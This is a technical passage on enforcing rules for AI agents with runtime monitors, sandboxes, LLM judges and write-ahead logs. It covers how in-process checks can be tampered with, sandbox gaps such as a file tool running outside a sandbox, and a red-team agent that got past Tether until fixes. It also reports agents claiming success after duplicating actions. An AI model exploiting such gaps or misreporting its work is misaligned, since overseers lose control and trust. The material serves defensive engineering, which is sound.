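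A runtime that checks a path after writing to it, or saves a log record after executing the call, has the same kind of bug. CBMC can detect an integer overflow without a description of the program's purpose, but it can detect a late check only if the contract specifies the order of operations. If that order matters, the owner should write that part of the contract rather than rely on a language model to infer it from code that may already be wrong.

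## Runtime assertions and monitors on tool calls

A programmer can enforce the order of logging and execution with one line in the agent runtime. In Python, the function that runs tool calls might look like this:

```
def execute(call):
    assert log.is_durable(call.id)
    return tools[call.name](call.args)
```

If the log holds no durable record of the call, the `assert` statement raises an error and the tool does not run.

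Python treats assertions as debugging aids, and its `-O` option removes every `assert` statement from the program. If the runtime uses `assert` to check that each tool call has been logged, it will execute unlogged calls without warning under `-O`. If the programmer wrote `assert log.save(call)`, the option also removes the code that saves the record. An ordinary `if` statement that raises an error avoids both problems.

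The function that sends data can't enforce the rule about secrets on its own, because it has no access to what other functions have read. The programmer can add a shared variable, `tainted`, but then has to update it everywhere the runtime can read a secret, and one omission can let a violation through.

The check also runs in the same process as the code it guards. An add-on tool loaded as a Python module can set `tainted` back to false or replace `execute` with a version that has no check. A shell command run under the same user account can edit the runtime's source files, and the change takes effect when the runtime restarts.

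### Moving the check into a separate monitor

Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor address these problems. The monitor must be always invoked, protected from tampering and small enough to verify.

"Always invoked" means the monitor receives every event the rules mention. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent runtime can pass all its tools through one dispatcher, but somebody may later add a tool that skips it. Giving the monitor control of the only network connection is safer, because a tool that skips the monitor then cannot send anything.

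A monitor usually has to run as a separate process under a separate user account to be protected from tampering. Neither the agent's commands nor the runtime's add-ons should be able to write to the monitor's code, rules or memory.

The monitor can be small. For the owner's four rules, its core is a short function that takes an event and the stored history and returns a verdict. An engineer could use Kani to check this function for every event and every history that fits in a table of limited size, and prove, for example, that no event resets `tainted`.

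A tool can also insert the checks into the program, which is a middle way between assertions and a separate process. Schneider describes prototypes that do this for Intel and Java programs, adding the check before each relevant instruction. The tool doesn't miss places that a programmer might, and only the inserted code can access the monitor's variables. However, the tool becomes part of the trusted computing base.

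### Evaluating rules about the past

The secret and logging rules use the operator `O`, "at some earlier event". A monitor can evaluate it without storing the trace. For a condition φ, the monitor keeps one Boolean variable h, which starts as false. At each event it computes a new value:

`h′ = φ ∨ h`

In words, φ has held at some time if φ holds now or held before. Because the owner's `O` excludes the current event, the monitor checks the event using the old value h, then replaces h with h′. If a rule's `O` included the current event, the monitor would use h′ for the check instead.

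The same idea handles permissions that expire. Suppose that a person's approval of a deployment lapses as soon as the agent edits a file. The monitor keeps a variable `ok` and updates it as follows:

`ok′ = approve ∨ (ok ∧ ¬edit)`

The approval is valid if it arrives now, or if it was already valid and this event is not an edit.

Suppose the coding agent makes two calls. Call 1 prints a private key, and call 2 downloads a package from the approved server. The monitor keeps `tainted` for the secret rule and the set `D` of calls with durable records for the logging rule.

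| Event | `tainted` before | `D` before | Verdict | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. durable(1) | false | { } | allow | add 1 to `D` |
| 2. execute(1) | false | {1} | allow | none |
| 3. read_secret | false | {1} | allow | set `tainted` to true |
| 4. durable(2) | true | {1} | allow | add 2 to `D` |
| 5. execute(2) | true | {1, 2} | allow | none |
| 6. send(packages.example) | true | {1, 2} | refuse | none |

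The monitor allows event 5 because starting call 2 breaks neither rule. It blocks event 6, when call 2 tries to connect to the network. A monitor that received only tool calls would have to determine from the text of call 2 whether it uses the network, which is hard to do for shell commands.

The engineer also has to decide when the monitor updates its state. The monitor should add 2 to `D` only after the disk confirms the write, because a durable record permits a later action. It should set `tainted` as soon as it allows the read of a secret to begin, because that flag blocks later actions. If it waited for the read to finish, another call running at the same time could send the secret before the flag was set.

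### A table entry for each call or file

The variable `tainted` takes one bit, however long the session lasts. The logging rule needs a table of call identifiers, because with a single bit, one call's record could satisfy the rule for another call.

This table can grow for as long as the agent runs. A million 16-byte identifiers take at least 16 megabytes, which is manageable, but a rule about individual files or network connections may add entries much faster. If each call runs at most once, the monitor can delete a call's entry when the call starts, so the table holds only calls that have a record and haven't started.

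Sometimes a better rule also needs less memory. Suppose the agent may delete only files that it created:

`∀p G (delete(p) → O create(p))`

Here the monitor has to store every path the agent has created. The formula is also slightly wrong. If the agent creates and deletes `/work/notes.txt`, and the owner later saves a file under that name, the formula allows the agent to delete the owner's file. It should require that the agent created the file and has not deleted it since. The monitor can then drop a path when the agent deletes the file, so it never stores more paths than the agent has existing files.

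Some safety properties need unlimited memory however they are formulated. In Schneider's example, a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, and the stored sum can grow without limit. He expected real security policies to need only modest storage.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider models a monitor as a security automaton, which reads each step a program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program continues and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise the monitor terminates the program just before it would complete a bad prefix. His automaton for "no send after file read" has two states, one for each value of `tainted`.

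A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It has no information about other possible runs or about the future of the current one, so it cannot enforce noninterference or a requirement that something eventually happens.

A monitor that can only halt the program also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "every tool call gets an answer within sixty seconds". Halting the program at the fifty-ninth second does not produce an answer or stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set time for a resource. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

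*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add them. An edit automaton can do both, so it can also delay an action by dropping it and inserting it later. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it does not change the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

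Suppose the runtime tries to execute call 2 before its record is durable. The monitor has four options:

- **Halt:** end the session.
- **Suppress:** refuse call 2 and let the session continue.
- **Insert:** save a record of call 2, wait until the disk confirms it, and then let the call run.
- **Delay:** hold call 2 until the runtime's own record becomes durable.

All four uphold the logging rule, but only inserting and delaying let the action run. Halting abandons the whole task because of one slow disk write. Delaying needs a deadline, because a failed disk would otherwise block the call forever.

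Delaying the call works here because the missing event comes from the runtime, but it could fail if the event had to come from the model. Suppose a rule requires the agent to record a reason for each deletion, and the monitor holds the deletion until the reason arrives. An agent that waits for the result of one call before making the next will never supply the reason.

For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter standard called precise enforcement. As long as a run obeys the rule, the monitor must let each action through before examining the next. They prove that if a program can attempt any sequence of actions, monitors can precisely enforce only safety properties, even if they can insert or suppress actions. This result applies to agents because their runtimes must be able to handle any sequence of tool calls.

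A monitor also can't insert something it can't produce, such as a signature made with a key it doesn't have or a person's approval. But it can insert a refusal, which counts as an answer under the sixty-second rule. A monitor with a timer can therefore enforce that rule by returning a refusal at the fifty-ninth second, although it should also cancel the tool, which may still be running.

### Three systems that check tool calls

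Published systems for agents differ in where they intercept a call, how they evaluate rules and how they respond to a violation. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language of rules with triggers. Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) uses a solver to check calls while the model generates them. ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) simplifies a temporal formula after each event.

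| System | Where it intercepts | What it uses to decide | What it does about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes | Python tests on the user's request and the run so far | stops, asks the user, runs a preset action, or has a language model reconsider |
| Agent-C | during generation, or after a closed model returns a call | the full trace and the current state of the tools | discards the call and has the model generate another |
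| ContrAgent | before a tool runs, and before its result reaches the model | the remaining formula, counters and stored values | blocks the call, redirects it, or asks a person |

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, predicates and an enforcement action. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the action is to ask the user. The language has no temporal operators, so a rule about the past needs a predicate function that searches the run so far.

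Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, using 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the hand-written rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. Excluding those categories raises the figure to 91%, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim of over 90%. Human reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The rules were based on the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the result is weak evidence of how well such rules handle risks that nobody anticipated.

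AgentSpec also stopped every hazardous task in tests with a household robot, and it kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the predicates added little delay, taking less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a run of the coding agent.

Agent-C can express rules about the past directly. It adds the proposed call to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix. Agent-C accepts the call only if Z3 finds a continuation that satisfies the rules, so Agent-C also rejects the call if the solver times out.

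With open-weight models, Agent-C controls generation directly. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument. Once the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and samples again. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C waits for the whole call, discards it if it breaks a rule, and queries the model again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the prompt.

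The check provides the safety, whether the system uses controlled generation or queries the model again. With the small model Qwen3-8B, every run obeyed the rules under both methods. On retail tasks, controlled generation discarded about 18 tokens per agent invocation, while querying again discarded about 257.

The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. Agent-C raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The starting figures match an average over all 199 tasks, but conformance varied widely between task types. Without Agent-C, Claude followed the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks and 24% of the adversarial ones. For airline tasks, the figures were 70% and 47%.

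Agent-C rejects any call that breaks the encoded rules, so a score of 100% mostly confirms that the implementation works and does not show that the rules capture everything in the written policy. The results on harm are more informative because they are based on malicious sequences of calls listed by hand for each adversarial task. Claude completed such a sequence in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

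Kamath and colleagues also prove that every call Agent-C accepts keeps the trace within the rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' state. If another employee cancels an order between Agent-C's check and the agent's call, the check may be based on outdated information.

On the same tasks with open-weight models, AgentSpec's conformance averaged 82.27%, compared with 37.79% for the same models without any guard. However, the researchers who ran this comparison wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. AgentSpec's predicates can be arbitrary Python functions, so more thorough rules might have scored higher.

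ContrAgent avoids storing the trace by simplifying each rule's formula as events arrive. For the rule "no refund until approval", the formula simplifies to "true" when an approval arrives, and the monitor has nothing left to check. If the agent tries to make a refund first, the formula simplifies to "false" and the monitor blocks the call. The time per event depends on the formulas, not the length of the trace. In tests with 38 to 65 rules, the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds.

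ContrAgent's formulas use only future-time operators, so the secret rule becomes `G (read_secret → G ¬send(h))`. This version is equivalent to the original as long as no single event is both a read and a send. The formulas also have no variables for individual calls, so to match a call with its own record, the engineer needs a predicate that compares a field of the call with a stored value.

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, with a guarantee about the agent, such as that it keeps refunds within the authorised limit. Separating the two lets an operator tell a broken service from a misbehaving agent. ContrAgent can withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

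Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement in seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks in each. An unguarded agent running gemini-2.5-flash avoided the forbidden outcome in 32% of the tasks that the rules prohibited. ContrAgent raised this to 98%. With a weaker version of the model, ContrAgent still scored 98%, while the score for an agent with the rules only in its prompt fell from 94% to 45%. This supports the argument that a check outside the model keeps working when the model changes.

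The same contracts did less well on recorded runs, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that no contract covered. The contracts caught only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs by gemini-2.5-flash, the model used in the live tests. The live score of 98% may therefore depend heavily on which tasks the agent receives.

All three systems fail at least one of Anderson's conditions. AgentSpec intercepts a function inside the agent framework LangChain, so other code in the same process could bypass or alter it. Agent-C relies on Z3, which is too large to test completely. ContrAgent depends on the agent framework to report events accurately.

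### Language models as judges

An owner can also give the policy in English to a second language model and have it judge each call, instead of writing formal rules. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a model trained for this purpose. Across their tests with open-weight agents, it raised conformance from 37.79% to 73.8%. In one failure, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order without first confirming the customer's identity, which the policy required.

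A language-model judge can score much higher than that. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, one matched ContrAgent's 98% on prohibited tasks, though it also blocked most of the permitted ones. Even with equal scores, the two kinds of check provide different assurance.

A deterministic monitor gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same trace and rules. Engineers can prove from its code that it refuses every trace of a certain kind, including untested ones. For an LLM judge, they have only an error rate measured on a sample of cases, which may not hold against an attacker who tries many wordings or plants text in a file the judge will read. If a judge misses 2% of forbidden calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, while a monitor with a correct rule refuses all 50.

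A monitor with a wrong rule fails every time the same case comes up. A language-model judge may recognise harm that nobody has managed to define. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones. It missed cases where the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent did, and AgentAuditor, which is built around a language-model judge, scored better overall.

A monitor can also act on an estimated risk. *PRO2GUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) records many runs of an agent, groups the situations into a small number of states, and estimates how often each state leads to every other. In one example, a household robot has put a fork in a microwave but has not turned the microwave on. The estimated chance of reaching the dangerous state is 34%, above the chosen limit of 5%, so the system intervenes. It can act several steps before a violation, whereas a security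 automaton acts only when the next step would break the rule. But the estimate assumes future runs resemble the recorded ones, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may behave very differently.

An owner can combine these methods without losing the monitor's guarantee if the judge or the risk estimate can only add refusals. Schneider shows that forbidding more runs never violates a safety property. If a judge can overrule the monitor, the guarantee depends on the judge. AgentSpec's option to have a language model reconsider raises the same issue, because the runtime also has to check the model's new action against the rules.

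## Enforcing sandbox rules on what a command does

A monitor can refuse a network connection only if something reports the connection to it. When the agent asks to run a script, the tool call contains the script's name and arguments. The connection comes later, from a process that the script starts. Therefore, engineers have to check the running process as well as the tool call to enforce sandbox rules on shell commands.

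### What the text of a call leaves out

Even a tool with one narrow purpose may do more than its call shows. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described only as writing text to a file but also sends the size of the text to a metrics service. Calls that look harmless separately can also cause harm together. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project with one call and publish the project with another.

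Analysing a tool's code in advance can establish that the tool writes files, but the path is usually supplied when the tool is called, so an analyser enforcing "write only under `/work`" would have to reject the whole tool. Adam and colleagues instead have developers wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path, and use code analysis to confirm that every operation has a wrapper. This suits tools with fixed code better than a shell, which may run a program that the agent has just written.

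According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a command's text against permission rules before running it, and the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox therefore still restricts an approved command that does more than its name suggests.

### Where a sandbox can enforce a rule

Operating-system access rules are the most direct way to enforce the write rule. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents a Linux feature that lets any process restrict its own access, even without administrator privileges. The runtime can start a process that limits its own writes to `/work` and then runs the agent's command. However, Landlock's network rules apply to ports, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic, so they can't allow the package server while blocking other hosts on the same port.

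A system call is a program's request to the operating system's core, the kernel, for example to open a file. Linux's seccomp filters accept or reject these requests by their type and numeric arguments. Programs pass a file's path as a memory address, which the filter can't follow, so a filter can ban a whole kind of operation but can't enforce the write rule. *Sandlock* (2026) uses Landlock for fixed file and port rules, seccomp for blanket bans, and a supervisor process for decisions that depend on the running program.

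A network proxy can enforce the host rule because it receives the name of each requested host, but it can't distinguish a download from an upload to the same server unless it decrypts the traffic. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox with the same limit, which its designers accepted so that the proxy would not have access to the content. An owner who wants to allow only downloads needs a proxy that decrypts traffic.

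*SideKernel* (2026) classifies agent sandboxes by whether they have their own kernel, as virtual machines do, or rely on the host's, as containers and access rules do. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a virtual machine's kernel still has to get out of the virtual machine. But a virtual machine doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that the owner has given it. According to Anthropic's *sandbox environments*, any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read.

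In their basic form, none of these mechanisms records where a file's contents came from. The secret rule depends on that history, and so does any finer rule that blocks secret data without blocking everything else.

### How Tether runs a command

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities presented in November 2026, adds this history. It handles each command as follows:

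1. Tether runs the command on a copy-on-write layer. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a disposable directory.
2. A tracer records the system calls of the command and the processes it starts.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
4. Tether translates the recorded calls and requests into abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including read, write, copy and upload.
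5. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the security labels.
6. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the file changes to the real disk. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy can't hold a request until the command ends, because the program may need a reply before it can continue. Tether therefore decides whether to forward or drop each held request based on the actions so far. Suppose a script uploads a public file and then tries to overwrite a protected one. Tether can discard the overwrite, but it can't recall the upload. No rule is broken, because the policy allowed the upload when it happened.

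A label says how confidential some data is: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. (A second part of the label, for whether the data is trusted, works in the same way.) Each file r has a label σ(r), and the agent's context, meaning the text the model has received, has a label T. Writing `⊔` for the higher of two labels, the main updates are:

- Read r into the context: `T′ = T ⊔ σ(r)`
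- Write to r from the context: `σ′(r) = σ(r) ⊔ T`
- Copy r to d: `σ′(d) = σ(r)`

The full copy rule also depends on a label on the destination's directory. Copying doesn't change T because the model doesn't receive the file's contents.

### The same upload, allowed and then denied

In the paper's main example, a company's inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The owner lets the agent read both but upload only public files to an outside site. The agent runs three commands:

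| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on a command's text would have to allow both or deny both.

The single `tainted` flag would also deny the third command if the monitor set it when the copying program read the inventory, but it would then deny every later upload. With a label on each file, the agent can still copy a public template to a new status file and upload the new file. If the agent had printed the inventory to its own context, T would have become Sensitive, and the paper's fuller policy would have stopped the agent from uploading even public files to the outside site.

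Labels also follow data through any number of copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the report becomes Sensitive. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about an agent's past events. Dogwood has no file labels, so a rule has to describe the chain of copies that led to the upload. If there are m kinds of copying action, covering every chain of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three kinds of action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies matches none of them. A broader Dogwood rule could block any file written after the agent read the inventory, but this would also block the harmless status file.

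### Proofs about traces of any length

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules and many exceptions, so a mistake would be easy to miss. They used the proof assistant Lean 4 to prove that seven safety invariants of this policy hold for every sequence of allowed actions, however long.

One invariant is that the context's label never rises to Secret. The proof of this part is short:

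- At the start, T is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
- Only two kinds of action change T: reading a file and receiving data from the network.
- The policy allows these actions only if the source's label is at most Sensitive.
- The higher of two labels that are both at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive.

So every allowed action preserves the property, which makes it an inductive invariant. The full theorem covers the data as well as the label, so data that was Secret at the start never reaches the context, even through a chain of copies. Proving this also requires showing that labels propagate with the data.

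A bounded search with k = 10 would cover at most nine copies followed by an upload, whereas this proof covers chains of any length. Containment queries also need no bound, but they cover only single actions.

If the proof attempt fails, the policy may be wrong, or the proof may need a stronger invariant. Tether then searches for a counterexample within a limited budget. A language model writes the proof or proposes the counterexample, and Lean checks the result. A mistake by the language model may waste time, but it can't cause a false invariant to be accepted as a theorem unless Lean itself has a fault.

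### Testing the translation from system calls

The Lean proofs begin with abstract actions. If Tether fails to recognise a copy, the report keeps its Public label and the monitor allows the upload, even though all seven theorems still hold. The guarantee about the real machine therefore depends on the translation into abstract actions, which Sistla and colleagues tested but did not prove correct.

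Proving it would take much more work. A program can move data between files with ordinary reads and writes, through pipes between processes, by direct transfer inside the kernel, or by giving a file a second name. The proof would need an accurate formal description of how Linux handles each one. System calls also don't show exactly how data flows inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the trace doesn't show whether the output depends on the input. Tether assumes that it does, which causes some false alarms but avoids missing a flow between the two files. It also blocks certain interfaces that could move data without ordinary read and write calls.

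The researchers built a fuzzer to look for mistakes in the translation. It generates a random plan of file operations, starting from files with known labels. The monitor evaluates this plan directly, which gives the expected verdict and labels. The fuzzer also turns the plan into a real script, choosing a random Linux mechanism for each operation, and runs the script in Tether. If the two verdicts or sets of labels differ, the translation is probably wrong. The fuzzer can find mistakes only in the mechanisms it can generate.

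The researchers also told an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past Tether by sending out or changing a protected file. The attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps they found, such as the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. This is useful evidence that the fixes worked, but there were only ten tasks, and a second language model filtered out actions beyond Tether's scope, so a stronger attacker might still find a way through.

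### Results on recorded runs

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its assigned work. The results cover runs whose actions Tether can model:

| Benchmark | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
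| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files and seven were requests to undeclared hosts. An owner might well want to block many of these. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent has no use for them.

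For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) judges each command. It caught 91.6% of the adversarial runs and blocked 9.7% of the benign ones. Giving it Tether's policy in writing lowered these figures to 89.2% and 3.5%. With the policy, it blocked 1.7% of benign runs on LinuxArena, fewer than Tether did, and missed two attacks. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup.

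Tether blocked all 344 attacks, which is a strong result, but the test data wasn't fresh. The researchers configured each task's policy without using information about the side tasks, but they refined the shared rules by running drafts on benchmark traces. The false-positive rates in particular may be higher for a new user with a new policy. The recorded attackers also weren't trying to evade Tether.

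An even more important limitation is that Tether's results cover only about 40% of the benign runs and 36% of the attack runs. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Kucukkurt and Elasky, 2026) describes a full set of 550 of each. Some of the rest are missing because the researchers couldn't replay them, for example when they couldn't emulate an outside service.

Sistla and colleagues report the out-of-scope runs only as percentages. Among the remaining runs that they could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used background processes or databases. Tether's tracer stops when the main command exits, so it can't follow what a background process does later, and it doesn't model how data moves inside a database. A stricter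 policy can block these operations or refer them to a person, but many ordinary software tasks need them.

### A file tool outside the sandbox

Tether's results also assume that every action goes through it. SaltBench, a benchmark that measures how working methods affect coding agents, shows how easily such an assumption can fail. Its designer had to keep the agents away from the reference solutions and the test equipment, so the macOS sandbox denied access to those directories, and tests before each experiment confirmed that it did.

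*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) reports that these tests missed a gap. The sandbox applied to shell commands and the processes they started, but the agent runtime itself executed the file-reading tool, outside the sandbox. The tests passed because they made all their reads through sandboxed processes. An agent could have opened a forbidden file by using the file-reading tool.

Hickey fixed this by generating permission rules for the runtime's tools from the sandbox's list of paths, which produced 132 rules for 11 paths. To test the fix, Hickey put a canary, a recognisable piece of text, in a forbidden file and asked the agent to read it. Without the new rules, the canary appeared in the agent's final message. With them, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file, and the canary appeared nowhere in the transcript. The run without the rules matters because the canary's absence alone could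 also mean that the test doesn't work.

A search of 278 transcripts from one affected experiment found no file-tool call to a forbidden path. This suggests that the gap didn't distort those results, but Hickey notes that a lack of exploitation doesn't mean protection was in place.

The benchmark later had a second gap, because each run's list of forbidden directories included only those that existed when the run began. In 48 of 520 runs, a directory for other runs appeared after the start, and 41 of those runs didn't have it on their list. A list of permitted directories avoids this problem, since anything new is forbidden by default. Claude Code's sandbox uses one for writes. For reads, it allows the whole computer except for denied directories, so commands can read credential files unless the user protects them.

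Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside its sandbox, so Anthropic warns that denying a path to sandboxed commands does not stop the Read tool from reading it. Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs them without it if the sandbox can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside, and a rule that already approves the command also approves the retry. Users can turn off both behaviours. Even then, a command with write access to the project could try to change the settings that define the sandbox, so Claude Code protects those files separately.

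*Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that some have no operating-system sandbox. According to the documentation for one of them, Pi, a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary" (*Harness Engineering*, 2026).

The alternative is to run the whole agent runtime inside a container or virtual machine. This puts the file tools and add-ons inside the same boundary as the shell, so the owner has fewer routes to check. But the agent's commands then share that boundary with the runtime, so the monitor and the log should stay outside it or have separate protection.

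## Logging before action through crashes, retries and delays

The owner's third rule requires a durable record of every action before the runtime executes it. If nothing ever failed, one check before each call would be enough to uphold this rule. But runtimes crash, networks lose replies and services act late, so the runtime also needs a log it can recover from.

### Intent and outcome records

The usual protocol writes two records for each tool call:

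1. The runtime assigns the call an identifier.
2. It writes an intent record containing the identifier, the tool and the arguments.
3. It waits until the disk or log server confirms that the record is durable.
4. It executes the call.
5. It writes an outcome record with the same identifier and makes that durable too.

The first four steps satisfy the owner's rule. The outcome record lets a restarted runtime skip calls that have already finished.

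Several agent runtimes have a documented version of this protocol. In *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), the agent appends each intended action, with the votes approving it, to a remote log before executing it. The runtime in *L3M* (2026) stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. *How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* describes a planned rewrite of the coding agent pi, in which the intent record also includes the identifier its result will have. An intent is complete only if an entry with that identifier exists.

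Some runtimes don't wait at step 3. LangChain documents one LangGraph mode that saves state only when the run ends and another that saves it while the next step is executing. A crash can lose recent state in either mode. By default, Pi's design does not guarantee that its records survive a power cut, so it would not meet the owner's definition of "durable".

The protocol comes from databases, where engineers call it write-ahead logging. A database writes a description of each transaction to a log before changing its data, and after a crash it uses the log to finish or undo incomplete transactions. It can do this because it controls both the log and the data, whereas an agent runtime usually controls only the log. The runtime cannot withdraw a sent email, and Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that an arbitrary program written by a language model has no predefined undo.

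### A crash at each step

Take an agent that charges customers through an outside payment service, under the same logging rule. A crash can leave four situations:

| When the runtime crashes | What the log contains | Has the service charged the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| before the intent record reaches the disk | nothing about the call | no |
| after that, but before the runtime sends the request | intent only | no |
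| after sending, but before the outcome record reaches the disk | intent only | perhaps |
| after the outcome record reaches the disk | intent and outcome | as the outcome record states |

Every charge has an intent record, but some intent records have no charge, so an auditor who counted intents as payments could count too many. The logging rule allows records without charges because requiring an action for every record would be a liveness property.

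The second and third crashes leave the same log, so a recovery procedure that reads only the log has to treat them the same way. It may charge the customer twice if it repeats the call, or never if it skips it. Adding an "about to send" record doesn't help, because the runtime can still crash between writing that record and sending the request.

Runtimes handle this choice differently. In pi's design, each tool declares whether it is safe to repeat. The runtime saves this declaration when the call starts, and repeats the call only if the saved and current declarations both mark it as safe, since the tool may have changed in the meantime. The Rust runtime salvor replays reads, but an unfinished write blocks the run until a person resolves it. Pydantic's *Step Persistence* marks the call "unknown_after_crash" and leaves the decision to the application.

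LogAct's executor doesn't automatically repeat an interrupted action. After a restart, a language model can propose commands to inspect the environment and then finish or undo the work. These commands go through the same checks as any others. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this recovery process will restore a clean state.

### Idempotency keys and queries

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request. A service that supports such keys executes a request at most once per key and returns the original result if it receives the key again. When the outcome of a charge is uncertain, the runtime can resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply, without charging the customer twice.

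If the service doesn't accept keys, the runtime can query it before retrying, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this cannot always work. When a request times out, either the service never received it or the request is still on its way and will take effect later. Until it does, every query returns "no charge" in both cases. A runtime that always completes the payment in the first case must eventually resend. If the delay is long enough, it will also resend in the second case, and the customer will pay twice. If the delay has a known limit, the runtime can avoid this by waiting for that limit plus any lag in the query results before it queries.

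Li tested this with nine language models and six simulated services. When the service had executed a write and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models repeated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked first. They produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes when the request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice, which raised no error to prompt a check. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

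Waiting two minutes before querying gave 99% exactly-once success when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%.

Li then added an optional key to every write that needed one. For four of the models, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from 58 retries in which the first attempt had no key or the agent had changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1". The runtime should therefore create the key itself and save it in the intent record, so it can send the same key after a crash.

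Some systems compute the key from the request instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time bucket. If the buckets are an hour long, a call at 9:59 and its retry at 10:01 have different keys, so the service may execute both. If the owner wants two identical payments, at 9:10 and 9:20, both have the same key and the service drops the second. Keys can also expire. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a tool recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default, so a call retried after a weekend outage could execute twice.

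Preventing duplicates doesn't by itself complete the log. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent runtime at chosen points and compared its records with what the target service had done. In 100 crashes after the action but before the outcome record, a version that had a durable log and keys but did not query the target produced no duplicates, yet left all 100 outcomes uncertain. The full version queried the target and resolved all 100. (Xu's runtime did not resend unfinished calls. With a service that returns the original result for a repeated key, resending would also have given the answer.)

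Xu built the target to support both keys and queries, and the thousands of trials reused 24 constructed cases. The results are good evidence that the mechanisms work as designed, but they don't show how often real services provide those mechanisms.

### Adding crashes and retries to the search

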